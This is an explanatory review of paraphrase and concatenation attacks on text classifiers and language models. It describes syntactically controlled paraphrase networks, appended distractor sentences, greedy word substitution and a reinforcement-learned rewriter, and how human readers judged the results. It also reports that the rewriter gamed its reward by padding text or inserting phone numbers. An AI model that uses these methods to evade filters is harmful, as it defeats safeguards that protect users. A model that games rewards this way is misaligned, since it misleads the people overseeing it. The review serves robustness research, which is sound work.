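# Paraphrase and Concatenation Attacks on Text Classifiers and Their Effect on Human Readers

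## What are paraphrase and concatenation attacks, and when do they count as successful?

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative. Paraphrase attacks and concatenation attacks are two ways of making such a model give the wrong label. A paraphrase attack rewords the text while aiming to keep its meaning, and a concatenation attack adds words or a sentence before or after the unchanged text. In both cases, the attacker wants to change the model's label but not the label a human reader would give.

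A sentiment classifier correctly labelled a line from a film review, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer", as negative. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) then ran the line through a program that rewrites sentences into a chosen syntactic form. The program returned "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", and the classifier labelled this version positive, although only the order had changed, apart from "a" becoming "the".

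Jia and Liang (2017) describe an early concatenation attack in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They gave a question-answering model a paragraph about Super Bowl 50 and asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The model found the correct answer, John Elway, in the paragraph. They then added one sentence at the end: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The model changed its answer to Jeff Dean, even though the new sentence is about a different man in a nonexistent game and the correct answer was still in the paragraph.

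### The tasks

Four tasks are common in research on these attacks. One is sentiment analysis, the task in the film-review example, which means classifying a text as favourable or unfavourable. It suits experiments with human readers because anyone can judge a review without training.

In natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. If the premise is that employers are still driving, and the hypothesis is that employers have continued to operate motor vehicles, the right label is entailment.

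Toxicity detection is the task of deciding whether a comment is abusive. An attacker wants to get an insult past the filter and have it still read as an insult, so a rewording that passes only because it removes the abuse does not achieve the attacker's goal.

Reading comprehension, the task in the Super Bowl example, is not strictly classification. Jia and Liang used SQuAD, a dataset of 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a stretch of words in the paragraph, so the model picks a passage instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Researchers score it with F1, which measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one. If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the model returns "quarterback John Elway", two of its three words are right (precision 2/3) and no correct word is missing (recall 1), so the F1 is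 0.8. "Jeff Dean" scores 0 because it shares no words with the correct answer.

Researchers first studied concatenation attacks on neural networks in reading comprehension. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) credit Jia and Liang with the first attack of any kind on a neural network that handles text. Attacks on simpler models are older. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the evasion of linear spam filters to work from 2004.

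### Why text needs a different standard from images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model errs although the correct answer has not changed. The idea became popular through work on images. The documentation of TextAttack, a software library for running attacks on language models, gives a standard illustration in *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*. An image classifier correctly recognises a photograph of a pig. After someone adds a little carefully chosen noise to the pixels, it classifies the photograph as an airliner with extremely high confidence. The two photographs look identical to a person, so the second one clearly still shows a pig.

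*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. There is a small exception, which *Fall of Giants* (2021) used for an attack, because some Unicode characters have zero width and are invisible on the page. An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter, but the smallest possible change to a text is a whole character. Small changes to a text can also alter its meaning. Zhang and colleagues give the example of deleting a negation, which can reverse the sentiment of a sentence, whereas altering a few pixels does not turn a cat into some other animal.

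Text attacks therefore need a standard other than invisibility, and TextAttack distinguishes two. Some attacks aim for visual similarity, changing a few characters so that the text looks almost the same. Others, including paraphrase attacks, aim for semantic similarity, which means that the altered text should keep the original meaning. Concatenation attacks are slightly different. They plainly add content to the original, but must leave the correct answer unchanged.

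### Paraphrase, edit and concatenation

Zhang and colleagues sort these attacks into several families, of which concatenation, paraphrase and edit attacks matter here. An edit attack changes individual characters or words in place. In their example, someone edits a hostile film review by changing "terrible" to "terrib1e", with the digit 1 for the letter l, and misspelling "weak" in a similar way. After the edits, Amazon's commercial sentiment classifier changed its rating of the review from 100% negative to 89% positive.

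There is no sharp line between edits and paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues count synonym replacement as an edit, while Morris and colleagues treat it as an easy way to produce some of the possible paraphrases. Both descriptions are fair, and the second is why human studies of synonym replacement have some bearing on paraphrase attacks. But a synonym swap usually keeps the sentence's structure, so a bad one leaves the reader with an odd word, whereas a syntactic paraphrase rebuilds the sentence and can lose a whole clause if done badly.

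That risk explains why concatenation came first. Jia and Liang saw paraphrase as the direct analogue of adding noise to an image, but decided against it because most edits to a sentence change its meaning and reliable automatic paraphrase was hard. Adding a sentence leaves the original intact, but the new sentence must not bear on the answer. If the attacker appends "Still, I loved every minute" to a negative review, readers' judgment of the review will change along with the classifier's label.

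The position of the added sentence also matters. Jia and Liang put theirs at the end of the paragraph. A sentence at the start would be where readers expect the topic, and one in the middle could separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

### The two conditions for success

Write x for the original text and x' for the altered one. Let f(x) be the label that the model gives and h(x) the label that a human reader gives. An attack succeeds when two things are true:

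1. f(x') ≠ f(x): the model's label changes.
2. h(x') = h(x): the human label does not.

There is also a starting assumption, f(x) = h(x), which says that the model was right to begin with. Put together, these imply that f(x') ≠ h(x'), so the model is now wrong about the altered text. (Where there are more than two labels, as in natural language inference, any wrong label will usually do, though an attacker may aim for a particular one.)

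The second condition is needed because a changed label doesn't always mean the classifier made a mistake. Suppose a program paraphrases a negative review but drops the word "not", and the classifier changes its label from negative to positive. The new label is correct because the new text is positive, so the attack has failed. A researcher who checks only the first condition will still record a success.

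This matters in practice because the attack success rate, the number usually reported, covers only the first condition. It is the share of attacked inputs on which the model's answer becomes wrong, which normally means different from the original text's label. In a worked example from TextAttack, a classifier labels 157 of 200 film reviews correctly. The attack skips the 43 reviews that the classifier already gets wrong and flips 128 of the 157, for a success rate of 81.5%. Suppose, for illustration, that readers would still give the original label to only three quarters of the 128 altered reviews. Then 96 of the 157 attacks meet both conditions, and the rate falls to 61%.

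Checking the second condition properly requires asking people, which is slow and expensive. The common shortcut is a similarity score. Another model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close the two lists are. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2025) defines success as misleading the target model while keeping the two texts close in meaning by such a score. A newer shortcut is to use a large language model as the judge. *LBA* (2026), an attack that sees only the classifier's final label, used GPT-4o to judge whether altered texts kept their meaning and read fluently, with human evaluators in a smaller role. Both shortcuts replace h with another model, and checking whether that model agrees with human readers still requires asking people.

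Tests of these attacks on human readers have often been limited. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, reviewed fifteen papers that introduced word-level or character-level attacks. Three used no human judges. Six tested both whether readers still gave the text its original label and whether it seemed natural to them, but five of those six had fewer than ten participants.

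### What to ask a reader

Whether a reader would still give the same answer is only one of several questions worth asking about an altered text. The others sound similar but have different answers.

*Validity* is the share of altered texts to which readers still give the original label, so it measures the second condition directly. *Meaning preservation* is the stricter requirement that the altered text should say what the original said. *Grammaticality* is whether the text follows the rules of grammar. *Naturalness* is whether readers take it for ordinary human writing, and its opposite is *suspicion*, the belief that a machine altered the text. *Coherence* is whether the parts of the text make sense together.

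Different changes to an invented review, "The plot is dull and I left early", show how these can differ.

| Altered version | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| The acting is dull and I left early. | Validity (still negative) | Meaning preservation |
| The plot are dull and I leaved early. | Meaning preservation | Grammaticality |
| The plot is dull and I effected a premature egress. | Grammaticality | Naturalness |
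| The plot is dull and I left early. Copper conducts electricity well. | Validity | Coherence |
| The plot is dark and I stayed late. | Naturalness | Validity |

Meaning preservation is normally a stricter requirement than validity, since a text that says the same thing should get the same label. Morris and colleagues found an exception in the task of telling Modern English from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Sentiment and toxicity tasks can come close to this because their labels depend partly on tone.

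Morris and colleagues object to studies that ask people how "similar" two texts are, because two sentences can look similar even when they differ by a word that changes the meaning. They recommend asking whether the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and requiring an average of at least 4. Dyrmishi and colleagues first show readers a single text and ask them to label it, judge its grammar and clarity, and say whether a human wrote it or a computer altered it. They then show the original beside the altered version and ask whether the meaning survived. This order makes sense because the target of a phishing email never sees the original.

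How many of these tests an attack must pass depends on its purpose. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that unnatural text is no real threat when people read the output, because fake news that looks machine-made will persuade nobody. Morris and colleagues are more permissive. People who download a pirated document know that someone has tampered with it and do not care, as long as they can read it. A researcher who wants to find out what a model has understood can also reasonably use text that no person would write, as Jia and Liang did in one experiment by appending ungrammatical strings of English words. Validity is the only requirement these uses share, because without it there is no error to explain.

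### Oversensitivity and overstability

Jia and Liang also proposed an explanation of what the two kinds of attack exploit. A model is *oversensitive* if its output changes in response to edits that preserve meaning, and *overstable* if it fails to detect edits that alter meaning. The classifier whose prediction reversed on the suffering child was oversensitive. Their example of overstability uses one sentence saying that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 and another saying that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. An overstable model treats these different claims as the same.

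On this account, paraphrase attacks exploit oversensitivity and concatenation attacks exploit overstability. A concatenation attack changes the model's answer, but the model is overstable in how it handles the added sentence. Jia and Liang built their sentences by changing key words in the question so that it asked about something else, then turning the result into a statement with a false answer in it. A careful reader notices the changed words and discards the sentence. The model is insensitive to those changes and treats the sentence as though it answered the original question.

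Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, define the two faults by inputs and outputs alone. An altered input is "fickle" if the model's label changes but the true label does not, which is the two-part condition for success given above. It is "obstinate" if the true label changes but the model's label does not (h(x') ≠ h(x) but f(x') = f(x)). Their obstinate example uses the sentences about driving employers. When they replaced "employers" with "employee" in the hypothesis, the model still predicted entailment, with 99.5% confidence.

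Chen and colleagues present their terms as new names for oversensitive and overstable, but the meanings don't match exactly. Under their definition, the model in the Super Bowl attack is fickle because its answer changed when it should not have, whereas Jia and Liang's definition makes it overstable. The two descriptions are compatible, since the first concerns the whole input and the second concerns the added sentence. Jia and Liang's account works best when the added sentence imitates something relevant. If a few unrelated words flip a sentiment classifier's prediction, the model can't have confused them with a relevant sentence, so oversensitivity seems the better description.

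The distinction matters when repairing a model. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, to withstand synonym replacement on a natural language inference task. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but the success rate of antonym attacks, in which the model keeps its label when it should change it, rose from 56% to 63%.

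## How can changing only a sentence's syntax flip a classifier?

The program that moved "there is no pleasure" to the end of a film review is a syntactically controlled paraphrase network, or SCPN. Iyyer and colleagues built it because classifiers' training datasets often contain little linguistic variety. They attacked LSTM classifiers, neural networks that process a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary after each word, so the same words in a different order produce a different summary. The classifier learns which label goes with which summaries only for the kinds of sentence in its training data. If reviewers rarely put "there is no pleasure" last, the classifier has had little chance to learn what label such a sentence should get.

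### How the paraphrase network works

A network needs many examples to learn paraphrasing, and nobody had published a large collection of sentence paraphrases written by people. Two members of the team, Wieting and Gimpel, had instead generated paraphrases by back-translation. They took a collection of English sentences with Czech translations and used a machine translation system to translate the Czech into English. This gave them a second English version of each sentence, usually with the same meaning but somewhat different wording. They made more than 50 million pairs this way.

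Iyyer and colleagues then ran a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure, on both sentences of every pair. The parser's output for "She drove home." is (S(NP(PRP))(VP(VBD)(NP(NN)))(.)). This describes a sentence (S) made of a noun phrase (NP) and a verb phrase (VP), with labels such as PRP for a pronoun in place of the words. In training, the network received the first sentence of a pair and the parse of the second, and had to produce the second sentence, so it had to take the content from the first sentence and the form from the parse.

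The network produces its output word by word. At step t it computes

h_t = LSTM([w_{t−1}; a_t; z_t])

and picks the next word on the basis of h_t. Here w_{t−1} is the previous word, a_t is a weighted average of the encoded original sentence, and z_t is a weighted average of the encoded target parse. The weights change at every step, so the network can draw on whichever part of the parse it has reached. It can also copy words directly from the original.

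Asking a user to write out a full parse for every paraphrase would be impractical. Iyyer and colleagues used templates instead, which are just the top two levels of a parse. The template for "She drove home." is a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, with everything below that left open. When they gave templates straight to the paraphrase network, however, it lost much of the meaning and often produced short, formulaic sentences. They therefore trained a second network, the parse generator, to expand a template into a full parse. The complete procedure has five steps:

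1. Parse the original sentence.
2. Choose a template from the twenty most common in the training pairs.
3. Use the parse generator to turn the template and the original's parse into a full target parse.
4. Give the original sentence and the target parse to the paraphrase network.
5. Discard the output if it shares too few word sequences with the original (an overlap below 0.5) or if its similarity score is below 0.7.

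The network followed the requested template exactly 51.6% of the time, or 64.5% when it received a correct full parse instead of a generated one. Plain back-translation, which has no target structure to follow, matched the same templates only 11.1% of the time and reused the original sentence's template 28.7% of the time.

Given the sentence "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" and a template that puts a subordinate clause first, the network produced "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief", which is close to the original. With a less suitable template, it produced "look at the time the thief comes", which means something else. Iyyer and colleagues blame such failures on forcing a sentence into a form that does not fit it. A template can also have too few clauses. In one example, a speaker asks for water because their lips are dry and promises to "try to tell you",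 but the template had room for only two clauses, so the paraphrase left out the promise.

Even the network's good paraphrases change more than syntax. "Excellent burglar" became "great thief", and "seem to be" became "will be". The network changes words less than back-translation does, but some of its success against classifiers may come from new words.

### The attack and the human checks

Iyyer and colleagues attacked two classifiers. One classified the sentiment of film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), many of them long and complicated. The other did natural language inference on SICK, a dataset of mostly short, simple sentences. For SICK, they paraphrased only the first sentence of each pair. They drew ten templates at random for each example and counted the example as broken if the classifier got the original right and at least one paraphrase wrong. For comparison,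 they ran the same test with the ten most probable back-translations.

The network broke 41.8% of the sentiment examples and 33.8% of the inference examples, while back-translation broke about 20% of each. These percentages are of all held-out examples, including those the classifier already got wrong. If the sentiment classifier was about as accurate on these examples as on its test set (83.1%), the attack succeeded on roughly half of the sentences it had originally classified correctly.

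The attack used no feedback from the classifier. Iyyer and colleagues suggested using the classifier's response to choose templates, and later rewriters use this kind of feedback.

They had people evaluate the paraphrases in two ways. Before the attack, three crowdworkers rated each of 100 pairs of sentences and paraphrases whose templates differed, using a scale of 0 (not a paraphrase), 1 (an ungrammatical paraphrase) and 2 (a grammatical paraphrase). The network's outputs scored 2 in 62.3% of ratings, 1 in 19.3% and 0 in 18.3%. Back-translation did about as well, with 65.0%, 17.3% and 17.7%, so asking for a new structure lowered quality only slightly. But workers still rejected nearly a fifth of these outputs, which had already passed the automatic filters.

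That test used sentences from the 50 million pairs and did not select paraphrases that fooled a classifier. Paraphrases that do fool one may well be worse, since losing the meaning is one way to change the label. The second test dealt with this directly. Three workers labelled each of 100 randomly chosen adversarial examples, and Iyyer and colleagues compared their answers with the original labels. The answers matched 77.1% of the time for sentiment and 77.7% for inference. (The makers of Adversarial GLUE, a later benchmark, had people screen this network's outputs before using them.)

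A paraphrase can easily keep a sentence's correct label while losing much of its meaning. One review called a film "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style". The paraphrase began "so he's filmed in a natural, unforced style", which drops the first two adjectives and describes a man instead of the film. The classifier changed its label, but most readers would probably still call the sentence positive.

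The network breaks about 42 of every 100 sentiment sentences. If 77.1% of these breaks are valid, the attack meets both conditions for success on about 32 of the 100.

| Task | Method | Broken | Label kept | Broken and valid (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SCPN | 41.8% | 77.1% | 32% |
| Sentiment | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 14% |
| Inference | SCPN | 33.8% | 77.7% | 26% |
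| Inference | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 17% |

The figure of 32 is rough, partly because the 41.8% is a share of sentences and the 77.1% is a share of individual paraphrases. The true number could be higher, because a sentence can have several paraphrases that fool the classifier and only one of them has to be valid.

The 77.1% also appears to be a share of individual judgments, because a majority vote on 100 texts would give a whole-number percentage. If so, about 69 of the 300 judgments went against the original label. The majority could have kept that label for all 100 texts, if the 69 dissents fell on different texts, or for only 66, if two workers dissented together on 34 texts. Sampling error adds about eight percentage points in either direction, if each text counts as one observation.

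Iyyer and colleagues also do not report how often workers agreed with the labels of the original, unaltered sentences. If workers would have matched 95% of those labels, the paraphrasing would explain only about 18 of the 23 points of disagreement. On the other hand, a worker who can't make sense of a garbled review still has to choose between positive and negative, and a guess would match the original label half the time.

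None of this is likely to reverse the network's advantage over back-translation on sentiment, where it broke twice as many sentences and its paraphrases were no less valid. Its advantage on inference is smaller, at 26 against 17 for back-translation.

### Retraining on the paraphrases

Iyyer and colleagues then tried to repair the classifiers by adding paraphrases to their training data. The share of broken examples fell from 41.8% to 31.4% for sentiment and from 33.8% to 19.8% for inference. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets hardly changed, moving from 83.1% to 83.0% for sentiment and from 82.1% to 82.7% for inference.

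Iyyer and colleagues did the same with back-translations and tested the result against the back-translation attack. The share of broken examples fell from 20.4% to 11.2% for inference but only from 20.2% to 20.0% for sentiment, where accuracy also dropped slightly. They attributed the sentiment result to the lack of syntactic variety in back-translations.

The main limit of the retraining result is that the training paraphrases used the same templates as the attack. Training on those templates may not help a classifier with others, and Iyyer and colleagues say the experiment shows robustness only to the templates used. They expected a larger and more carefully chosen set of templates to help. Even after this training, the sentiment classifier still failed on almost a third of the examples.

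### The failure on quiz questions

The same network did far worse on trivia questions. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) tested it on Quizbowl, a competition in which each question is a paragraph of clues to a single answer. The network can handle only one sentence at a time, so they gave it the shortest sentence from each question, often the last and easiest clue. In a random sample of 200 paraphrases, only six (3%) kept all the original information.

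The network repeatedly got names wrong. It turned "name this elegy on the death of john keats composed by percy shelley" into "name was this elegy on the death of percy shelley", so the author of the poem became its subject. In a clue about the German author of "the sorrows of young werther and a two-part faust", it dropped Faust and changed young Werther to "mr. werther". This surprised Wallace and colleagues, because the network can copy words from the original. Their example of a success barely involves syntax. It replaces "employed" with "hired" in a sentence about Marco Polo.

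Most of the gap between the network's 77% score in one study and its 3% score in another probably comes from what each study measured. A film review can lose half its content and still be negative, whereas a quiz clue has to identify one answer among thousands, so a single wrong name can ruin it. The three-point rating is a closer comparison because workers judged whether the output was a paraphrase, and about 82% of ratings accepted it as one. But the rating didn't require the output to keep every detail. It also used sentences like those in the network's training data, after automatic filtering, while Wallace and colleagues do not mention using the filters.

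The two results are therefore compatible. The network can preserve a broad judgment, such as "this review is negative", much more reliably than it can preserve facts. Preserving the judgment may be enough for an attack on a sentiment classifier, but a 77% validity rate there is no reason to expect similar results on tasks where the answer depends on details.

Wallace and colleagues had quiz enthusiasts write questions while an interface showed them a model's guesses and the words that had influenced it. In a sample of 100 of these questions, 38% used paraphrase to avoid wording from the model's training data. Others used new clues or required extra reasoning. Experienced players were right 89.7% of the time on sixty of the new questions and 84.2% of the time on sixty standard ones. A neural model that the writers had not targeted was 54.1% accurate on standard questions and 32.4% accurate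 on the first round of new ones. Because the two sets contained different questions, these results don't measure the effect of paraphrase alone, but they do show that careful writers can make text harder for a model without making it harder for people.

### Later syntax-controlled paraphrasers

Later researchers looked for ways to control syntax without millions of paraphrase pairs. In *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, Huang and Chang (2021) trained a program called SynPG on ordinary single sentences. SynPG receives a sentence's words in no particular order and the sentence's parse, and learns to rebuild the sentence. To get a paraphrase, the user supplies the same words with a different parse.

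In a human evaluation on the same three-point scale, SynPG's outputs were grammatical paraphrases in 44.3% of ratings, ungrammatical paraphrases in 32.0% and not paraphrases in 23.7%. Back-translation scored better, with 63.6%, 22.4% and 14.0%, but it often kept the original structure. When Huang and Chang counted only grammatical paraphrases that also matched the requested parse, SynPG scored 28.9% and back-translation 11.0%. The difference between the two measures shows that changing a sentence's structure creates more chances for error than staying close to the original.

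Because SynPG ignores word order, it can mix up the roles that words play in a sentence. Given "The dog chased the cat on the street" and a passive template, it returned "The dog was chased by the cat on the street". For another sentence, it returned "When Tom comes, John will send a gift to Christmas". A filter based on shared words would have trouble catching either mistake because the outputs contain nearly all the right words.

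In *Unsupervised Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Generation with Abstract Meaning Representations*, Huang, Iyer and colleagues (2022) addressed this by replacing the unordered words with a graph that records who did what to whom. Their program put the dog and the cat in the correct roles. However, they measured its overall quality by overlap with reference paraphrases and did not ask readers to rate it.

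Syntactic control is still difficult with large language models. In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 had difficulty following a parse given in a prompt. When given a parse that fitted "There is always a chance", GPT-4 produced a sentence about "a big problem", although the parse had no place for an adjective.

Their own method builds many candidate sentences in parallel. As the sentences grow, a second model scores how well each one fits the target parse, and the program drops weak candidates and copies strong ones. This raised the syntax F1 score, which measures agreement between the output's parse and the target, from 12.31 for GPT2-large and 35.33 for Llama3-8B to about 93 for both. However, the method controls only syntax and does not start from an existing sentence, so an attacker would need to add a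 requirement that the output preserve the original sentence's meaning.

### Tests on newer classifiers

Both studies that introduced later paraphrasers also ran the original SCPN attack on newer classifiers. The 2022 study trained its classifiers with a standard Hugging Face script. The tasks were sentiment (SST-2), deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), and inference (RTE). An example counted as broken if any of up to five altered versions changed the prediction. Both studies also retrained the classifiers on paraphrases from SynPG.

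| Task | Broken, 2021 | After retraining, 2021 | Broken, 2022 | After retraining, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 46.7% | 39.6% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase detection (MRPC) | 52.8% | 35.5% | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Inference (RTE) | 58.3% | 33.9% | 58.1% | 40.3% |

Better accuracy evidently did not remove the weakness. The newer sentiment classifiers were about 92% accurate on unaltered sentences, compared with 83% for the LSTM, yet five attempts broke as many of their examples as ten attempts had in 2018. The inference results are weaker evidence, because those classifiers were right only about 62% of the time on a task with two possible labels, and a classifier that is often close to guessing will change its answer easily.

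Retraining gave weaker protection in the second study, and almost none for sentiment classification. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary text in both studies. In the 2021 study, for example, sentiment accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.9%.

All these figures count only changed predictions, and it would be wrong to apply the 77% validity rate from 2018 to them. In paraphrase detection, for example, the correct label depends on whether two sentences mean the same thing, so it may change when the altered sentence has lost a clause.

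More recent work tests large language models, usually with one controlled rewrite at a time. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of syntax and vocabulary changes on 23 models. For syntax, they used a parser to identify which changes a sentence allowed, such as active to passive, then had a language model make the change while keeping the words. This avoids the unsuitable templates that caused many of SCPN's failures.

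On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, the syntactic changes lowered accuracy by an average of 1.64 percentage points and synonyms lowered it by 7.72. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the losses were 2.72 and 3.38 points of F1. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on surface vocabulary than on sentence structure. Their example gives some reason for caution about the size of the difference. In a question on the psychologist Abraham Maslow, synonym replacement turned the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, into "Ladder of necessities". A person might also struggle with that change, but they report no test with human readers.

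The 1.64-point loss is not directly comparable to SCPN's 41.8%, because SCPN had ten attempts at each sentence and needed only one to work. If each attempt had an independent 5.3% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 42% of the time (1 − 0.947^10 ≈ 0.42). Real attempts on the same sentence are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates how small effects add up over repeated attempts.

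The average loss of accuracy also understates how many answers change, because changes from wrong to right cancel out changes from right to wrong. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) tested this with 1,000 fill-in-the-blank questions. Rewrites such as active to passive lowered the unmodified model's accuracy from 76.21% to 72.34%, a loss of just under four points, but changed its answers to 8.1% of the questions. A version with an added component that supplies parse information changed only 1.7% of its answers.

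The newest test also has the most carefully checked rewrites. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four models how far they agreed with political statements, such as one about whether event organisers should be able to request vaccination certificates. They rewrote each statement, for example as a passive or in the form "It is X that...", and checked all the single rewrites by hand. They asked each question 30 times and counted a flip only when a model clearly agreed with one version and clearly disagreed with the other.

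Combining two meaning-preserving rewrites flipped the smallest Gemma model (4 billion parameters) on 12.6% to 16.1% of the statements, depending on the combination, and the two larger models (12 and 14 billion) on at most 3.1%. Some of that difference is because the larger models gave more neutral or uncertain answers, which the flip rate excludes. An opinion has no correct label, so these flips are inconsistencies rather than errors in the sense used for SCPN. They are still better evidence than SCPN's results that structure alone can reverse a model's answer, because the rewrites change little else.

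## Do rewrites aimed at a particular classifier keep the meaning?

SCPN chose its templates at random, without using the classifier's output. An attacker who can see that output can try many rewrites, keep the ones that push the classifier towards the wrong label, and build on them. This makes an attack far more effective, but a search that selects only for a changed label will tend to find rewrites that change the meaning, because that is often the easiest way to change the label. Attackers therefore add a rule for preserving meaning, and the value of their results depends on how good that rule is.

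### Greedy search over sentences and words

A 2018 attack called joint sentence and word paraphrasing rewrites both whole sentences and single words. It was tested on classifiers for fake news, spam and Yelp reviews. In the sentence stage, the program compares paraphrases of different sentences, keeps the one that moves the classifier's score furthest towards the wrong label, and repeats. In the word stage, the program uses the classifier's gradient to pick a few promising words, then looks for the best combination of replacements for them. The gradient measures how sharply the score responds to a small change in each word's numerical representation. The program could replace up to 20% of the words, and candidate paraphrases had to reach a similarity score of 0.75.

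Trying every combination of word substitutions would be impossible. With 15 alternatives per word, a 100-word text has more than 10^44 versions in which exactly 20 words differ. A greedy search makes the best single change available at each step. This is fast but can miss changes that work well only together.

The designers proved that, for some simple networks, there is a limit to how far a greedy search can fall short of the best achievable score. In these networks, allowing more changes never lowers the best achievable score. Changes also have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity, so a replacement adds at least as much to the score of a lightly altered text as to that of a heavily altered one.

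The greedy search is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Suppose the attacker may make m changes, and the best set of m changes would raise the score by G. At any point in the search, making all m of those changes would close the remaining gap between the gain so far and G. Because returns diminish, at least one of them must close at least 1/m of that gap by itself. The greedy search picks the best single change, so each step leaves at most (1 − 1/m) of the previous gap. After m steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m × G, which is always less than G/e, or about 37% of G.

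The score that the greedy search is guaranteed to reach may or may not be high enough to change the label. Suppose the label changes when the score passes 0.5 and the text starts at 0.05. If the best set of changes would reach 0.95, the greedy search is sure to reach about 0.62. If the best set would reach only 0.65, the search is sure to reach only about 0.43. The proof also covers only simplified networks, such as a recurrent network with a single hidden value, while the LSTM in the experiments had 512. It covers only the classifier's score, so it doesn't show whether the changes keep the meaning.

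The attack cut the LSTM's accuracy from 93.3% to 16.5% on news and from 96.4% to 30.0% on Yelp reviews. In one example, a classifier rated a report on the 2016 Brussels bombings as 100% real before the attack and 71% fake afterwards. Among other changes, the five men who "played a part in" the bombings became five people who "took a shot in" them. A word-by-word substitution attack on the same article distorted the meaning more, raising the number of attackers at the airport from three to twelve.

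Five people then read and labelled 60 texts each, half of them altered. Their majority vote was correct for all the Yelp reviews and 80% of the emails, in both the original and altered versions. For news, it was correct for about 70% of the original articles and 50% of the altered ones. The designers concluded that the altered texts were faithful to the originals. The results for reviews and emails support this, but guessing would also produce 50% on news. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which suggests ten texts in each group, so the drop on news could come from two articles.

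### A paraphraser that learns from the classifier

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, used the classifier's output to train the rewriter itself. They started with an ordinary paraphrase model and applied reinforcement learning, a method in which a model produces an output, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. The reward for a rewrite was

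r = max(0, min(10, 35 × δ × V))

where V is the fall in the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and δ is 1 if the rewrite passes every validity check and 0 if it fails any of them. A rewrite that lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 earns 7 if it passes and nothing if it fails. The cap of 10 means that a fall of more than about 0.29 earns nothing extra.

The training subtracts two terms from this reward. The first is the average reward for rewrites of the same text, so a rewrite gets credit only for beating that average. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's word choices move away from those of the original paraphraser, which helps keep the output coherent.

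The checks are meant to stop the model from fooling the classifier with invalid rewrites. One model tests whether the rewrite contradicts the original, another scores how similar the two are, and a third judges whether the rewrite is acceptable English. Roth and colleagues added two more rules after seeing what the model did in training. The rewrite must be within 30 characters of the original's length, and the model may not add a phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless" to the start or end.

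A model that rewrites text to fool a classifier needs rules that keep it from garbling the text or changing its meaning. One review said that the film *Safe Conduct* "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye". The model learned to cut reviews like this to two words, pad them with "and and and", or insert phone numbers. It also learned to drop "fails to", which turns the criticism into praise.

After training, the model generated up to 48 rewrites of each text, and an attack counted as successful if at least one rewrite passed the checks and fooled the classifier. With the most effective generation method, the success rate rose from 14.5% to 85.5% on film reviews and from 11.3% to 88.1% on financial news. These figures come from the best of three training runs, which varied a good deal.

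In a small human check, three of the researchers labelled rewrites of 41 financial sentences as positive, neutral or negative, without knowing which program had written each one. By majority vote, the untrained paraphraser's successful rewrites always kept the original label, compared with 59% of the trained model's and 50% of those from the strongest word-by-word attack. The untrained model fooled the classifier on only 18 of the 41 sentences, and those may have been the easier ones. Still, the gap between 100% and 59% is strong evidence that optimising against the classifier damaged the paraphrases, although all the rewrites had passed the automatic checks.

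The trained model still produces more valid attacks than the untrained one. The annotators judged a version that succeeded on about 80% of financial sentences, compared with 13% for the untrained model. If 59% of the trained model's successes are valid, it produces about 47 valid attacks per 100 sentences, compared with the untrained model's 13. This estimate is rough, partly because the trained model usually produces several successful rewrites of a sentence and an attacker needs only one of them to be valid.

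Some of the published successes are doubtful even without a formal study. *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2022), a short earlier paper by the team, lists a rewrite that cuts a sales figure from "EUR 59.9 million" to "EUR 59". The later paper applies the method to a classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The model changed "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?", and Roth and colleagues present this as staying close to the original meaning. But the new question could be a request for directions instead of a place, which would change the correct label.

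### People and a language model against a lie detector

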